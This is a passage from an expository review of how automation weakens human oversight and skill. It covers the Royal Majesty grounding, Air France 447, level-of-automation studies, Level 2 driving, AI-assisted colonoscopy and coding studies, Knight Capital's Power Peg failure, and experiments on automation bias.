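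Experiments from around the same time support the claim about noticing faults. Christopher Wickens and C. J. Kessel found that people detected failures better in a system they were controlling by hand than in one they were only monitoring. A person at the controls sees how the system responds to their actions, so a wrong response is easier to notice.

### Decisions that nobody can check in time

Bainbridge found a deeper problem with monitoring. A company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well.

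The computer's speed alone can make this impossible. Suppose it adjusts 40 valves twice a second. To confirm a single adjustment, the operator would have to repeat the calculation. If that took one minute, the computer would make 4,800 more adjustments in the meantime, too many for the operator to keep up with by concentrating harder.

The operator could instead ask whether the computer's decisions look acceptable overall, but this requires an independent idea of what an acceptable decision would be. If the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough for these decisions, the operator has no sound basis for rejecting one. A surprising adjustment may be a mistake or the kind of improvement the company wanted.

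The argument is strongest where checking an answer is as hard as finding it, but checking is sometimes easier. A computer may need hours to fit 500 exams into a timetable. A clerk can then check fairly quickly that no student has two exams at the same time, but not whether a shorter timetable is possible. Similarly, a plant operator may be unable to tell whether the computer chose the best valve settings but can still see that the pressure is below the safety limit. So a person can often enforce a few limits on a machine whose decisions they cannot evaluate, provided they have reliable readings of the quantities that matter.

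### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground on a shoal east of Nantucket, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people on board. It was sailing from Bermuda to Boston, and its officers thought it was about 17 nautical miles east of its actual position. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million, according to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

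The autopilot steered the ship along a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating each new position from the last one, the compass heading and the speed. These estimates did not account for the wind and sea, which were pushing the ship to the west-south-west. Over some 33 hours the error grew to 17 miles, or about half a mile an hour. At the ship's average speed, this put it only about a degree and a half off course, too little for anyone to feel.

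The receiver did indicate the change with a one-second chirp, and from then on its small screen showed "SOL" and "DR", meaning that it had no satellite position and was using dead reckoning. But the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch usually sat. It also marked its data as invalid, but another company had made the autopilot and had not programmed it to check for that mark. The map on the central console therefore looked the same as before and showed the ship on its track, which made it an inadequate display by Degani and Heymann's test.

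To catch bad positions, the officers relied on an autopilot alarm that sounded if the GPS position and the autopilot's own dead-reckoning estimate were more than 200 metres apart. The alarm had worked on earlier voyages, when the satellite signal became erratic. But now the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed readings as the autopilot. The two estimates were wrong by the same amount, so the alarm did not sound.

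The master required his officers to plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour. They copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart repeated the receiver's error and seemed to confirm the map. To get the coordinates, they had to read the screen that showed "SOL" and "DR". All the watch officers knew what these letters meant, but all testified that they had not seen them before the grounding. They had written down the numbers without taking in what the instrument showed.

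The ship also had a Loran-C receiver, which worked out its position from radio stations on land and was correct at the site of the grounding. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 that day and found their positions about a mile apart. At the average rate of drift, the positions should have differed by about 14 miles. The NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking the receivers.

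On the last evening, the officers had several more chances to discover the error. The chief officer had the watch until 20:00 and the second officer after that.

| Time (approximate) | What there was to notice | What the officer on watch did |
|---|---|---|
| 18:45 | A radar target where the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes should have been | Assumed it was that buoy, without seeing it |
| 20:30 | A yellow light, then several high red lights, reported by the lookouts | Acknowledged the reports and did nothing |
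| 21:45 | No sign of the second buoy | Told the master he had seen it |
| After 22:10 | Blue and white water dead ahead, reported by a lookout | Acknowledged the report and did nothing |
| 22:20 | The ship swerved and heeled over | Switched to manual steering |

The radar target was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the one the chief officer expected, that happened to appear at the right time and in the right direction. He could not see it in the glare of the setting sun, and he thought he did not need to confirm it because the GPS and the map agreed. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, which ships in the traffic lanes normally cannot see. The second officer later said he had reported the second buoy because he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and that perhaps the radar had not picked it up. Both men relied on the display to explain away evidence that it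 was wrong.

When the ship swerved, the master ran to the bridge and switched on the second radar, setting its range to 12 miles because the one in use was set to six. He saw that Nantucket was less than 10 miles away and ordered a hard turn to the right, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could respond. The second officer had taken the wheel five minutes earlier, with no idea where the ship was.

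The error had gone unnoticed for about 33 and a half hours, according to the NTSB's timestamps. The NTSB wrote that it was more than 34 hours, which fits the length of the whole voyage. A shallow-water alarm might have alerted the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding, but it was still set to zero, its harbour setting.

The NTSB thought that automation had put the officers "out of the control loop". Officers used to gather information about their surroundings and steer the ship by it, but now they passively monitored equipment that did both. In effect they were "sailing the map display". The autopilot's manufacturer had warned in its manual that navigators might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly.

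The accident closely fits Bainbridge's argument, but one case cannot show how much of the trouble came from passive monitoring. The displays concealed the fault, the cruise line had not bought formal training on the equipment, and the second officer lied to the master. The two lookouts also had nothing to do but watch, yet they reported the lights and the breaking water. They were looking at the sea, while the officer they reported to was relying on a screen that showed nothing wrong.

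### What people lose when they stop deciding

Experimenters can vary how much a person does while keeping the task the same. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris did this with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies rules to reach decisions, could help choose what to do. They compared five arrangements:

1. The person decided without help.
2. The system made suggestions and the person decided.
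3. The system chose, but acted only if the person agreed.
4. The system chose and acted unless the person vetoed it.
5. The system chose and acted, and the person could only watch.

The expert system then failed, and everyone had to make the decisions alone. People who had worked with full automation took longer to decide and had lower situation awareness than those who had been deciding all along. Intermediate levels of automation did less harm than full automation, and Endsley and Kiris concluded that the level of control people kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost.

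Automation mainly weakened one part of situation awareness, the understanding of what the facts meant for the task. People who used it perceived the basic facts about as well as the others did. Inattention should have made them miss those facts too, so Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. A person who has to choose a route must weigh the facts against each other, while someone who only watches can read them without putting them together. Similarly, memory researchers have found that people remember words better if they have produced them themselves than if they have only read them.

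Bainbridge stressed that people's attention fades when they monitor a machine, and a louder alarm or a shorter shift might help with that. But Endsley and Kiris's result suggests that even an attentive monitor may also understand the situation less well than someone who has to make decisions about it. On the Royal Majesty, the second officer heard every report from the lookouts but failed to put them together.

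### Pooling 18 experiments

Later experiments gave conflicting results, and most were too small to be conclusive on their own. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues pooled the results of 18 of them. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, such as a system that only diagnosed a fault and one that also recommended a repair.

The studies measured different things in different units, so the researchers compared rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau runs from +1, when two rankings order every pair of items the same way, to −1, when they order every pair in opposite ways. A tau of 0 means the rankings have no overall tendency to agree or disagree. A positive tau for performance means that people tended to do better with more automation.

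| Measure | Studies | Average tau as automation increases |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.509 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.337 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 |
| Workload, as people rated it themselves | 12 | −0.242 |

More automation improved results when it worked and worsened them when it failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The first three averages were statistically significant, though the two negative ones only modestly so (p = 0.03 and 0.049). The drop in workload just missed the usual threshold for significance.

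The studies behind these averages often disagree. Of the 11 that measured awareness, five found that it fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose. One of those two was *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley herself and David Kaber. The researchers also counted some errors as signs of lost awareness, such as failing to react to a problem that the automation had not flagged. A person might make that error for other reasons, so the awareness figure is a less direct measure than it looks.

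The trade-off seemed much sharper where machines went from analysing information to choosing actions. In the six studies that compared these two kinds of system, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The researchers suggest that choosing actions themselves keeps people aware of the situation, much as Endsley and Kiris had argued.

However, only two of the six studies measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same research group in Berlin. One of them, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), had 56 engineering students look after the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When a valve or sensor failed, the students had to find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand during the 60-second repair. One group worked without help.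 The others had an aid that diagnosed the fault, one that also listed the necessary actions, or one that did both and carried out the actions once the student agreed.

The students did better with the aids and found the work easier. When they had to go back to working by hand, only those who had used the most automated aid had problems. Another aid chose the actions too, but only listed them for the students to carry out, and its users recovered normally. So in this experiment the trouble began when the machine carried out the actions as well as choosing them. The Onnasch analysis gives good reason to expect more difficulty as machines take over later stages of a task, but there is little evidence that the difficulty begins precisely when they start to choose actions.

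### The dispute over trained operators

Most participants in the 18 studies were students, and only three studies used experts in realistic simulations. A student who has practised a task for a few hours may lose track of it much sooner than a professional with years of experience. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning tested this in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator, with different amounts of help from a computerised procedure system. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

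In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a 2018 set of slides, Jamieson and Skraaning also reanalysed four older nuclear simulator studies. In one from 2002, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. However, most of the participants were engineers working alone rather than operating crews. In another, from 2009, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators stepped in when something failed. The researchers searched the data for moments when a crew had fallen out of the loop and found 17 probable cases. Jamieson and Skraaning examined these and concluded that they did not show the expected decline in performance.

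In 2020 Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the 2019 experiment had tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the simulated plant failed to close, but the procedure system kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation itself breaks down or gives bad advice. If an aid for handling faults keeps working during a fault, a better aid may well lead to better results.

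They also objected to how the experiment measured awareness. It asked operators to judge how important various readings were at a given moment, but not to say what the readings were. An operator can know that the state of a relief valve is crucial and still not know whether the valve is open. The crew at Three Mile Island would have understood the importance of that valve, but they did not know it was stuck open.

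Wickens and colleagues also objected that the study had eight crews per condition, which may be too few to detect a real effect, and that it did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and performance during failures. They added that the operators' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems fit the lumberjack effect, but that Jamieson and Skraaning had given these ratings little weight. In their slides on what appears to be the same experiment, Jamieson and Skraaning had marked such a rating as support for the effect.

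The objection about the valve is a good one, but the experiment is still relevant. Bainbridge worried about operators who have to handle an abnormal plant after a machine has been doing their work, and a plant with a valve stuck open is abnormal. The crews' results are evidence that computerised procedures need not make professionals worse at handling such a plant while the computer is still helping. The results don't show how crews would perform if the computer had just stopped or had sent them to the wrong step.

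Some evidence suggests that professionals are vulnerable to the second kind of failure. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 study by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder in which pilots used decision aids to deal with ice on the aircraft. Correct advice helped them, but with wrong advice they did worse than with no aid, especially when the aid recommended an action as well as identifying the type of icing. The pilots often followed the wrong advice even though they could feel from the aircraft's behaviour that it was wrong. Jamieson and Skraaning include this study in their list of realistic experiments, but only for its routine result, in which more automation helped.

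Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how large the effect is among experienced people and whether it also appears when automation simply stops. A convincing test would have licensed crews work with the procedure system until it failed, and would ask them about the actual state of the plant. It would also need more than eight crews, which is difficult because there are few licensed operators and they are needed to run plants.

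Another, more basic problem for Jamieson and Skraaning is that it is hard to measure how automated realistic work is. Using data from a 1998 study, they tried to calculate the degree of automation in six realistic scenarios from how often automatic devices acted, how long they ran and how much the operators did by hand. Different formulas gave different answers, and the researchers could justify almost any classification. An experimenter in a laboratory can add one function to an aid and leave everything else alone, but changing the automation in a real plant also changes the work, so it may be impossible to tell which of the two affected the operators.

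### Drivers who look away

Partly automated cars provide evidence from a much more common task. In a Level 2 car, the system steers, brakes and accelerates, while the driver must watch the road and be ready to intervene. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies comparing Level 2 driving with manual driving, with 1,482 participants in total. Nineteen took place on real roads and the rest in simulators.

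Drivers looked away from the road more when the automation was on, with a standardised change of 0.51, where 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Glances at places other than the road and the instrument panel also increased, so drivers were not just checking what the system was doing. The effect did not differ significantly between real roads and simulators, and there was no sign that journals had published only the positive results.

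The evidence that drivers also take up other activities, such as using a phone, is weaker. The overall effect was small, at 0.28, and three simulator samples accounted for most of it. On real roads the difference was 0.11 and not statistically significant. There were also signs of publication bias, so the true effect may be even smaller.

On average, supervising the car took practically the same mental effort as driving it. This result needs care because the measures disagreed. Drivers' reaction times on a side task suggested slightly more workload with automation, while their own ratings tended to suggest less. When they had a second task to do in both modes, they rated driving by hand as clearly more demanding.

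Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers get bored when the car takes over and look around to keep themselves occupied. This is plausible but somewhat at odds with their finding that workload did not fall. Perhaps workload does fall at first, and drivers raise it again by looking around. Averages over a whole drive cannot show whether that happens.

Drivers who look away also don't necessarily lose track of the traffic. The US road safety agency's guidelines on distraction concern single glances of more than two seconds, and a driver who takes many short glances at the scenery might still notice a car braking ahead. Vasta and Biondi excluded studies that looked only at how people take back control, so their analysis cannot show how much longer drivers took to respond after looking away. It does show that many drivers of Level 2 cars spend less time watching the road, the one thing the design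 still requires of them.

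## How skills and knowledge of the machine are lost

A driver who looks away can look back at the road within a second, but a lost skill takes much longer to recover, and people may not notice that they lack it until they need it. Researchers call this loss deskilling. Pilots who learned to navigate by hand may get worse at it once a computer takes over, while younger pilots who have always had the computer may never learn. Organisations can also lose knowledge of their own machines when the people who understood them leave. A refresher course may restore a faded skill, but it does little for people who never had the skill, and nobody can teach the course if the last person who knew the machine has left.

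### Air France 447

In the early hours of 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. It was flying at 35,000 feet on autopilot, and the captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals then probably blocked the Pitot probes, the small tubes used to measure airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed, and the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected.

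The fault also changed how the aircraft responded to its pilots. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover. Normally the A330's computers prevent a stall, however hard the pilot pulls back on the stick. Without reliable airspeed readings, the computers switched to control rules called alternate law, which lacked this protection.

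| Minutes and seconds after disconnection | The aircraft | The crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Level at 35,000 feet | The pilot in the right-hand seat takes over and soon pulls the nose up |
| 0:11 | Starting to climb | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 0:46 | Above 37,000 feet and slowing | The stall warning starts to sound continuously, and the nose stays up |
| 1:37 | Back near 35,000 feet, falling at about 10,000 feet a minute | The captain returns, and the co-pilots tell him they have lost control |
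| 4:23 | Hits the ocean | Everyone on board dies |

About a minute after the disconnection, all the speed displays were correct again, and they stayed correct until the aircraft became too slow for them to work. Neither co-pilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, which was based on the angle of the nose and the thrust.

The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. French investigators suggested several reasons. Another alarm was sounding for much of the time, and the pilots got no message that the speed readings disagreed. The guidance bars on their displays sometimes indicated that the nose should go up. The pilot flying may also have thought that the aircraft was going too fast. The warning was misleading, because it stopped when the aircraft became so slow that the computers rejected the sensor data. When the pilot later lowered the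 nose, which was the right thing to do, the data became valid and the warning started again.

The investigators also found that neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude, or to handle unreliable airspeed there. Both had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed within the previous six months, but its symptoms were different from those they now faced. At cruising altitude, the wings are already close to the angle that sets off the stall warning, so a pilot has to make small, precise corrections. The investigators wrote that this kind of flying "cannot be improvised" and called for regular exercises in it.

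The co-pilots could hardly have forgotten the skill they lacked, though people often cite the crash as an example of pilots losing their skills to automation. Nobody had taught it to them, and they had little chance to learn it on the job because the autopilot flies the cruise. The captain is more likely to have forgotten a skill, since his training for the older Airbus A300, on which he qualified in 1990, included a simulated stall at 33,000 feet. But he came back about a minute and a half into the emergency, when the warning was coming and going, and had not seen how the emergency began, so his failure to recognise the stall doesn't show that he had forgotten what one was like.

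This crew was typical of those in the earlier incidents that the investigators studied, where almost every crew that heard the stall warning found it surprising and thought it irrelevant.

### What pilots keep and what they forget

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, and all had learned to fly on basic instruments and to navigate by radio beacons. But only two still sometimes practised flying without the autopilot and the flight director, the system that shows a pilot which way to steer. None practised navigating by beacons alone.

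The pilots could still fly by hand. Arriving at an unfamiliar airport without either aid, they left their assigned course once in 48 opportunities and missed seven of 48 assigned speeds. With the autopilot on, they missed four speeds. The difference was not statistically significant, though the pilots seemed a little rusty.

The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that goes with manual flying. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, all but one of the 16 made at least one significant error. Four did not set the final approach course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after breaking off the approach. They remembered how to operate the old radio equipment, but made errors because they lost track of where they were and what they had to do next.

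The researchers also blocked the simulated speed sensors, which made every speed reading in the cockpit wrong, much like the fault on Air France 447. All 16 pilots said that something was wrong, and 15 worked out what it was, but 15 also followed the false readings until the stick shaker warned them of a stall. Half the pilots triggered this warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times. Unlike the Air France co-pilots, 14 pilots in the experiment lowered the nose at the first warning. But they had already dealt with two other instrument failures in the experiment, so they were probably better prepared for a failure than a crew on an uneventful night flight.

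Pilots who had practised at their airline recognising strange instrument readings did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures, which may not prepare pilots for others. Similarly, the Air France crew had practised for unreliable airspeed but did not recognise it when it came in another form.

Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost. A 1971 study measured this loss by training people to fly on instruments, then retesting them after keeping them from flying for four months. Their manual control held up well, but their grasp of procedures declined considerably. Together, the two studies make it likely that the airline pilots had once been better at navigating, and that their decline was not simply due to age or ability.

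The pilots in the simulator also reported every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, which means that mind-wandering accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in errors. Casner and colleagues think that pilots who follow the flight in their heads while the computer navigates may keep up their skills. But people who are easily distracted might also navigate worse however much they have practised, and a correlation among 16 pilots isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

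If the pattern holds, standby operators will gradually become less able to work out what the machine was doing and what has failed, which they have to do before they can control it by hand.

### Doctors who worked with AI and without it

In medicine, researchers can measure a skill on thousands of real patients. During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards. Hospitals can now buy AI tools that analyse the video during the examination and mark possible growths.

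In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of four Polish centres that had started using AI in colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before their centres introduced it and the three months after. According to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the share of these examinations that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for other factors, exposure to AI was still associated with 31% lower odds of finding an adenoma.

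The doctors may have become used to the tool pointing things out and searched less carefully without it. But the researchers used existing records and did not assign anyone to use AI or go without, so the season, the mix of patients or some longer trend could also have lowered the rate.

The doctors were also busier, so fatigue or haste may have played a part. The centres in the study performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. In the 734 examinations with AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, also lower than before the tool arrived. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the tool only partly made up for the skill the doctors had lost.

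A later study in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same decline. It covered 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 doctors performed before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more. This measure is easier to record than the adenoma rate because it doesn't require a laboratory result, but it depends on the doctor's estimate of size.

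Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. None of these differences was statistically significant. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, but the three doctors with the lowest starting rates did few examinations in this phase, which raised the average. Once the researchers accounted for which doctor had done each examination, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start. So there was no clear sign that these doctors had lost skill or learned anything lasting from the tool. But this comparison did not adjust for differences in the patients, who were older in the last phase and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease. Both changes tend to raise the rate, so they could have hidden some loss of skill.

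The study was too small to rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio between the first and last phases ran from 0.76 to 1.12. From a starting point of 28.3%, that range runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. The doctors also went through the phases in a fixed order over many months, so improvement with experience could have hidden some deskilling.

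The two studies also differed in that the Polish doctors were switching between examinations with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that deskilling may disappear once the tool is gone. They mention an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when they had AI help. If that explains the Polish result, the doctors may have lost a habit of searching rather than the ability to recognise a growth, and the habit may come back quickly.

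Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after the tool was introduced, but the doctors could have improved for other reasons over that time. The Polish result is an early warning that later studies have not confirmed so far. But a hospital that uses AI for only some examinations is in the same situation as the Polish study, and the Norwegian study does not show that doctors there would keep their skills.

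### Learning with the machine already there

The pilots and the experienced doctors learned their skills before the machine took over part of the work. Bainbridge warned that automated plants relied on operators' earlier manual experience, which later generations would not have. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) similarly argue that users of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, may never develop the basic skills they need to step in when an agent fails. This can happen even to an expert, such as an experienced programmer who uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar programming language.

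In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this kind of learning in a randomised experiment. They recruited 52 programmers, mostly junior, who regularly used the language Python but did not know Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for writing programs that do several things at once. Everyone received a short introduction and had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. One was to write a timer that printed every passing second while other parts of the program ran.

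Half the programmers worked without AI. The others could ask an AI assistant that had access to their code and could write the full solution. Afterwards everyone took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used. It tested whether they could read code, find errors in it and explain the concepts behind it.

The AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.01). The AI group also finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, which used up much of the time they saved by using it.

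The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The programmers without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned. This is worrying for oversight, because people who check a machine's code need to be able to find its mistakes.

The researchers then watched recordings of everyone's screens and sorted most of the AI users into six groups. The table uses figures from a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works.

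| How they used the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it to check and fix their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
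| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers who had no AI. So people could use the assistant and still learn. Those who asked only about concepts were also faster than everyone except the people who handed the whole job to the assistant.

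But the programmers chose how to use the AI, so the table can't show that asking questions caused the higher scores. More curious or knowledgeable programmers may have asked better questions and would have scored well anyway. The highest score comes from only two people, too few to recommend their method over the others.

The comparison between the two main groups is more reliable because the programmers were randomly assigned to work with or without the AI. Even so, those without it may have started slightly ahead, since six of them got full marks on a preliminary quiz about this type of programming, compared with three in the AI group. The final quiz also came straight after the tasks, which the researchers had told everyone to do as fast as possible. The experiment therefore shows that people with the AI learned less in one hurried session, but it didn't test whether they would still be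 behind after a year on the job.

### The forgotten code at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of code it had stopped using nine years earlier. A 2013 order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, describes what happened.

Knight had a system that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Knight stopped using one of the system's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code in place. When Power Peg was in use, a counter stopped it once it had traded enough shares to fill a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. If anything switched Power Peg on after that, it would keep sending orders even after the customer's order had been filled.

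In 2012 Knight's programmers wrote a new function for an upcoming New York Stock Exchange programme. They meant it to replace Power Peg, and they reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. In the last days of July, a technician missed one of the system's eight servers when copying the new code. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed. The same flag now started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

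When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders in rapid succession. Knight's staff tried to find the fault while trading continued. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Returning to the previous version is a standard remedy for a faulty update, but here the previous version contained Power Peg. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so they activated Power Peg on those servers too.

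It took about 45 minutes to stop the trading. By then the system had turned 212 customer orders into over four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Although high-frequency trading usually leaves people no time to act, Knight's staff had time to attempt a fix, which made things worse. They had the authority and technical access to change the system but lacked an accurate mental model of it, so they could not predict the effect of their fix. Disconnecting the system from the market would have required much less knowledge of how it worked, but Knight had no adequate written plan for such an emergency.

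Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. Someone who knew what Power Peg was, and that it should no longer exist, might have understood from a single email where to look, but anyone else would have seen an unfamiliar name in an automatic message.

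Some people at Knight must have known about Power Peg, since they planned to delete it. The SEC's order deals with the firm's controls rather than its staff, and does not establish whether the people who built Power Peg or moved its counter had left by 2012. They may have forgotten about it, or they may have still worked there and nobody thought to ask them. In any of these cases, the firm as a whole no longer had the knowledge when it needed it.

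### Programs without anyone who understands them

Better records might have helped Knight, but the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought that programmers could never write down everything they know about a program. In his 1985 essay *Programming as Theory Building*, he argued that people who write a program build up a "theory" of it. They know why each part is there, how it relates to the task and what a change would disturb.

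He gave the example of a team that took over a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. The team had the complete code, thorough documentation and advice from the original programmers, but still proposed additions that ignored what the compiler's design could already do, even where the documentation discussed it at length. The original programmers saw the problem at once and suggested simpler solutions. Years later, after other people had taken over without such advice, so many additions had piled up that the original design no longer served its purpose.

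Programmers often learn to maintain strangers' code by reading it, changing something and seeing what happens, much as the earlier Lion Air crew experimented with the cutout switches. Naur's conclusion that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if it continues to run, is therefore too pessimistic as a general rule. But learning this way takes time and a safe place to experiment, and Knight's staff had neither once the market had opened.

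Naur also assumed that somebody understood the program when it was new, which is less certain when an AI agent writes it. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked 54 computer science students to build a website for a game similar to noughts and crosses. Some had an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, general snippets of code, so they had to write the program themselves or adapt the snippets.

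Afterwards the students answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets included in the questions. For example, they had to recall which functions the code contained or predict what would happen if a particular line changed. Then they had 20 minutes to add new features, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help.

The students with the agent built more accurate websites in less time, but they understood them much less well, with a difference of more than 0.8 standard deviations in their answers. They could review every change before accepting it, and the agent summarised what it had done, but neither feature made up for not writing the code. Those who pasted in the instructions or accepted edits automatically tended to understand the least.

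Their lack of understanding did not clearly stop them from changing the code later. On average, the agent's users did slightly better at adding the new features, because they started from more complete websites. Among students whose first websites were equally good, the agent's users did worse. This comparison is hard to interpret, because a student who built a good website without an agent was probably a better programmer than one who built an equally good website with one. Balepur and colleagues measured the students' background knowledge with a 12-question quiz, which captures only part of that difference.

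The students were also answering questions about a small program they had finished minutes earlier, and nobody had told them to expect the questions. A professional who expected to maintain the code might read it more carefully. But professionals often return to a program after months, when they remember less of it, and the program may be thousands of times longer.

Students who knew more about web programming understood their code better, whether or not they used the agent. But among students who used it, those who knew more did not build noticeably better websites. An employer who judged these students by whether their websites worked could not have told which of them could repair one.

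## How people come to approve what they have not judged

Many organisations that hand work to a machine have a person approve the result. That person has the final say and often has the skill and information to judge the result well, yet people regularly approve things they have not judged for themselves. Psychologists studying aviation in the 1990s called this automation bias, where a person relies on a machine's output, or on the lack of a warning from it, instead of looking for evidence.

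### Missed problems and wrong advice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, someone follows the machine's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without a computer aid on a simulated flight task. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students each flew eight short flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and displayed what to do. The researchers warned these students that the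 aid could fail, and told them that the gauges and map were always right. Over the eight flights, the aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for another six.

| What the aid did | Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave correct instructions | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave wrong instructions | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
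| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it did not announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. They also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although the gauges and map on the same screen contradicted them. Almost a quarter followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

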